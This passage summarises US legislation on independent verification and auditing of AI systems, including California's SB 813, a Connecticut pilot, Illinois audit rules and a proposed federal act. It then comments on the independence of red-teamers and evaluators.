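American states have begun to legislate for independent evaluation of AI. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, allows organisations to be officially designated as verifiers if they demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use them. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five such organisations. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits of catastrophic risks. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require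 assessments every six months by federally licensed organisations.

These laws concern organisations that verify or audit AI systems. They don't appear to set rules for individual red-teamers whom developers hire to search for faults. That is probably acceptable for the search itself, but independence matters more for the people who choose what to test and decide whether the results are serious. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to set the criteria for which systems need independent verification, partly to ease fears that evaluators will impose their own ideology.
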